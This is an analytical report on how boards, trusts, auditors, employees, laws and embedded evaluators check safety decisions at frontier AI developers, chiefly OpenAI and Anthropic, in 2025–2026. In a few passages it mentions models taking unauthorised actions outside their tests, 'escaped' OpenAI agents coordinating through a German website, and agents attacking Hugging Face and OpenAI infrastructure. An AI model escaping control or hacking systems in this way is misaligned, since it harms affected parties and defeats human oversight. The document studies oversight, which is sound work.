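Keeping safety staff's skills up to date is harder. NASA's handbook warns that technical authority depends on the ability of the people who hold it, and Sullivan told Congress he was worried about having enough engineers to oversee submarine work after years of downsizing. The problem is worse in AI, because training methods change so fast that someone who spent two years only reviewing other people's models might no longer understand how the newest one works. A developer could prevent this by rotating researchers through the safety team, but a researcher who expects to return to a product or research team next year has a reason not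 to annoy that team's manager, even if someone else signs this year's appraisal.

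## Checks on executives by boards, auditors, employees and the law

A safety chief who takes a dispute to the board, as a bank's risk officer must, gains little if the directors don't know enough to overrule the chief executive. Safety staff can also seek help from auditors, regulators, outside evaluators and colleagues who might resign with them, but these groups differ widely in what they can make a company do.

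| Who | What they can compel | What they can only ask for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board | Reports from executives, the reversal of a launch, a new chief executive | The staff's cooperation |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The replacement of most directors | The dismissal of an executive, a larger safety budget |
| Internal auditors | Records and interviews, with the board's backing | A change to a budget or launch date |
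| Employees | Nothing, though they can leave | Chips, colleagues, more time |
| EU Code of Practice, for companies that sign it | Assigned responsibilities, "appropriate" resources | A particular budget |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, reports of some incidents | A particular budget |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing | Documents, interviews, access to models |

### When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman

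OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors had no duty to maximise investors' profits, which left them freer than almost any other board to put safety first. Within five days Altman was set to return as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) cites reports that OpenAI's directors felt Altman had withheld important information from them and even lied, but it advises caution about such reports. The directors gave almost no details in public. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so loyalty to Altman may not have been their only motive.

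OpenAI's board had full formal authority to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't run the company without the staff. For a dismissal to last, directors need evidence they can show to employees, and a successor those employees will work for. The episode shows how weak a board can be in a company that depends on a few hundred people. It is less useful as evidence about safety disputes, because the law firm that reviewed the dismissal concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused it.

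OpenAI's directors now have clearer rights to information. Under the company's 2025 framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee, which Altman left in September 2024, can review launch decisions and demand reports from executives. There is no public record of the board using its power to reverse a launch. The right to demand reports also doesn't help when directors don't know about a problem, as was the case with the 2022 test in India until an employee told them.

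### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, chose a different arrangement. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic. Its main power is to choose directors. In late 2023 it chose one of the five directors and had a right to choose three later, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. A spokesperson said that even then the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. In May 2025 the trust appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings to the board, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025).

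Since the company's stock market listing in November 2026, the trust has held a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. It still can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to persuade its chosen directors to remove him, or replace them with others who would.

Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly own a company, Founder LLC, whose single share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A majority of the founders decides how to cast those votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, so four people can outvote all other shareholders combined. The founders include the chief executive, the president, the chief science officer and the head of computing, so the people who allocate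 money and chips also control most of the votes that could be used to object.

Founders' control of shareholder votes protects a founder who wants to delay a profitable launch from a shareholder revolt. But shareholders sometimes want more caution than managers do. The Straits Times gives the example of Meta, which agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Meta had for years resisted activist shareholders who raised the subject at annual meetings. At Anthropic, a similar shareholder proposal would fail if four founders opposed it.

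The trust is therefore the main check inside Anthropic that the founders don't control, and it needs good information to be useful. Under the company's May 2025 policy, the trust received reports on each model's dangerous abilities and safeguards, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's own staff wrote those reports. The board has since set up a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

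The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes an odd side effect of the trust's power. Because the trust can elect most of the board, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

The trust's only publicly known actions so far are appointing directors. It is not known to have removed one or opposed the executives over a safety decision.

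### Auditors who report to the board

Directors usually work part-time and get most of their information from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. Internal auditors are meant to reduce this dependence by checking how well a company manages its risks and reporting to the board instead of to the managers they check.

Most listed companies use the three lines model, which divides responsibility for risk as follows:

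- **First line:** the teams that make and sell the product, and who manage its risks from day to day.
- **Second line:** specialists, such as a chief risk officer's staff, who help those teams and challenge their decisions.
- **Third line:** internal auditors, who tell the board whether the company's risk management works.

According to Schuett, the chief risk officer reports to the board on the size of the risks, and the head of internal audit advises it on how reliable that report is. At an AI developer, the engineers who train a model would belong to the first line of defence, and a safety team that reviews their work would belong to the second. OpenAI blurs this distinction by having its safety staff report to a vice-president of research.

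Schuett argues that auditors could find weaknesses that a developer's own staff overlook or play down. A company may fail to test for a dangerous ability, or its laboratory tests may not predict how a model behaves in use. The people who test a model during training are often those building it, and they have reasons to want good results. Auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and check whether a company fulfils the purpose of its safety framework or only meets its formal requirements. They could also be a confidential contact for whistleblowers.

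Internal audit seems particularly well suited to disputes about resources, because an auditor can count chips without having an opinion about superintelligence. In late 2023, an auditor with access to OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets could have told the board how many chips the Superalignment team had received, and that nobody had defined the 20 per cent of compute it had been promised.

Schuett also describes the drawbacks of auditing. Auditors annoy busy people and can delay launches. If they had found flaws in the six months of safety work on GPT-4, repeating that work might have added weeks or months. Executives can also gain informal influence over auditors who are formally independent. Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI.

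Schuett replies that delay can benefit the developer too, since Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example is only partly reassuring, because investors can't see a poorly designed test for biological weapons the way they could see Bard's mistakes.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) write in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that auditors can study the model itself, the security and monitoring around it, or the way the company makes decisions. They expect audits of decision-making to cost least and to stay accurate longest, because governance structures change slowly. Such audits may go out of date sooner at OpenAI, which reorganised its safety teams in July 2026 and again in August.

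Audits are also hard to schedule. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days, so three could come out between annual audits. More frequent audits would take more of the safety staff's time. In-house auditors are less likely to leak secrets than an outside firm, but they are also less independent. A company can combine the two by employing a head of audit who brings in outside specialists.

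### What the governance scores measure

Developers' published frameworks describe few of these arrangements. Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50 per cent on one it covers in moderate detail but with important gaps, and 100 per cent on one where it meets the highest standard.

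| Company | Risk governance overall | Executive risk officer | Internal audit | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

The median governance score for all twelve companies was 20 per cent. A company that copied the best existing provision for each criterion would have scored 75 per cent, so developers could improve a good deal without devising new ones.

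The scores cover what companies promise in these documents, not what they do. Google DeepMind scored below xAI, where former employees described almost no safety work, but Google DeepMind may well have better procedures than it publishes. Even at Anthropic, which scored 75 per cent for outside audit, the reviewers would check only whether the company had followed its procedures, so it could pass by carefully following poor ones.

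Anthropic's scores are for the May 2025 version of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026. In that version, the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties included "the allocation of sufficient resources" to carry out the policy. Few published documents connect safety to resources so directly. But Jared Kaplan, who held the post, was also the company's chief science officer, so he had other uses for those resources.

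### When the threat to leave works

Employees have no formal say over a launch, but a company can't train a model without them. The 2023 revolt at OpenAI succeeded because nearly everyone made the same simple demand and had a job waiting at Microsoft.

Safety staff seldom have that advantage. Suppose the larger invented company would lose $40 million by delaying a launch for two weeks of extra tests, and replacing each tester who resigned would cost it $3 million. One tester's threat to leave wouldn't change the decision, but fourteen testers acting together could, if the chief executive believed them. Even then, the company might launch on time without them, whereas losing the engineers who train its next model would hurt it almost at once. OpenAI's Superalignment team did not get more chips as a result of members leaving in 2024, and the company disbanded it.

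Leaving has another drawback for employees who want more caution. If the people most worried about a company's models resign, fewer of the remaining staff will object to the next launch.

The largest joint action by employees in 2026 put more pressure on governments than on executives. In July, more than 1,100 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if necessary (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). By early September, more than 1,300 had signed (Fortune, 2026).

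Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and their companies endorsed it within hours. This support made signing safer for junior staff, but it also meant that signatories weren't asking for anything their employers opposed, and executives could support the letter without giving safety teams more chips.

Fortune attributes the training pauses at both companies partly to the letter. The letter may have helped, but the companies already had enough reason to pause because their models had just taken unauthorised actions outside their tests.

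Researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September attracted at least as much attention. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "gambling with our lives", as WYSO reported. He also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

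Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Coxon's posts had by then drawn responses from lawmakers in both parties, and the attention probably helped bring about these promises, though Amodei may already have been planning his. Such resignations will get less attention as they become more common. Employees who think a competitor is just as reckless also gain little by threatening to join it.

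Recruits may have more influence than people who resign. In an essay quoted by thezvi, Amodei wrote that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He said those companies then almost always became more interested in it. Thezvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. A researcher with several offers could also ask each company for a written promise of chips, which is easier to get before joining than after.

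By November, some staff wanted much more than a slower pace. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside the two companies. They described disputes over whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to keep training new ones. Some employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

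Anthropic replied that a model can still be dangerous if only its own staff use it. The company said it was prepared to delay or withhold releases, even if this proved expensive. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. The article can't have caused the six-week training delay that Anthropic announced within days of it, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its October prospectus. Executives also can't tell from unnamed sources how many people would resign.

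Employees who would rather stay and report a problem need protection. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, a route to the directors if the complaint was about that officer, and protection from retaliation. It also promised not to use contracts that would stop former staff from raising safety concerns. California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain safety employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law.

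Whistleblower protections have gaps. If only four people have seen a test result, reporting it anonymously does little to hide who made the report. The protections also mostly cover dangers and violations of rules, and a shortage of chips or testers usually doesn't count as either. A team could report a shortage as a breach only if the company had promised a specific amount.

### What the law requires

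The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and a company can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice. Under the Code's eighth commitment, a signatory must assign responsibility for managing those risks and for checking that its methods are adequate. According to Gomez and colleagues, it must then report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The company can choose whether internal auditors or someone else does the checking.

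Under the same commitment, the people responsible for managing systemic risk are supposed to have appropriate staff, money and computing power. None of these rules comes closer to requiring a safety budget, but this one doesn't specify an amount. A regulator could start by comparing what a safety team requested with what it received. Executives who had refused a request for chips without recording a reason would find it hard to defend the allocation as appropriate.

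California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers models used only inside the company, and to describe the internal governance that puts it into practice. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A $1 million fine would cost the larger invented company about as much as delaying a launch by eight hours, and bad publicity and lawsuits would probably worry it more.

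Each company writes its own framework, so it can lower its legal risk by promising less. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy. Thezvi objects that this gives the company one document for the law and another "for real". Having two documents has some merit, since a company that could be fined for breaking any voluntary promise would make fewer of them.

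SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents, but WYSO reports that the threshold is high. Outside researchers found that a group of escaped OpenAI agents had been using a German website as a message board since May. They wrote that OpenAI appeared to know about the activity and had never disclosed it. OpenAI did not respond to questions about this.

More than 15 states have opened investigations into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. State investigators can usually demand internal documents, which someone reading a published framework can't do. But their investigations start after the damage is done, so they can't restore testing time that a manager cut months before. They may affect budgets mainly through managers who expect investigators to read their emails one day.

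### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators can review decisions while executives are still making them, if the company gives them access. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. It gave them limited data, and they described their review as "brief". Agents had also compromised part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which some researchers considered the more serious incident, but OpenAI investigated that without involving outsiders.

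Anthropic went further in October by giving six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The METR employees can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can ask them to leave out customer data, legally privileged information and some details of a model's design. METR can then say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biological risk nonprofit, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

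METR has shown that it will criticise Anthropic in public. In May 2026, it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the survey was too small and too crudely worded to reveal much about the overall risk.

Even so, evaluators have less access than the companies promised, as thezvi complains. Some limits are reasonable, since an evaluator may later work for a competitor, but a model's design can also affect its safety. If a new design made a model's reasoning harder to read, METR might be able to warn the public but not be free to explain the problem.

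Six people are also very few for a company with about 5,300 employees. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the reading. METR could narrow the task by reviewing only a sample, such as every request for testing time or chips that managers refused in one quarter.

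Evaluators' independence also depends on who pays them. The first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Anthropic pays for the work, so Accenture, like NASA's old safety offices, relies on money from the organisation it checks. The two companies also already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

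Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed an agreement at the White House to accept independent evaluations, but the agreement is voluntary. If Anthropic ended METR's access soon after a critical report, people would notice, which gives METR some protection. They would be less likely to notice if Anthropic kept the number of evaluators at six while the company doubled in size.
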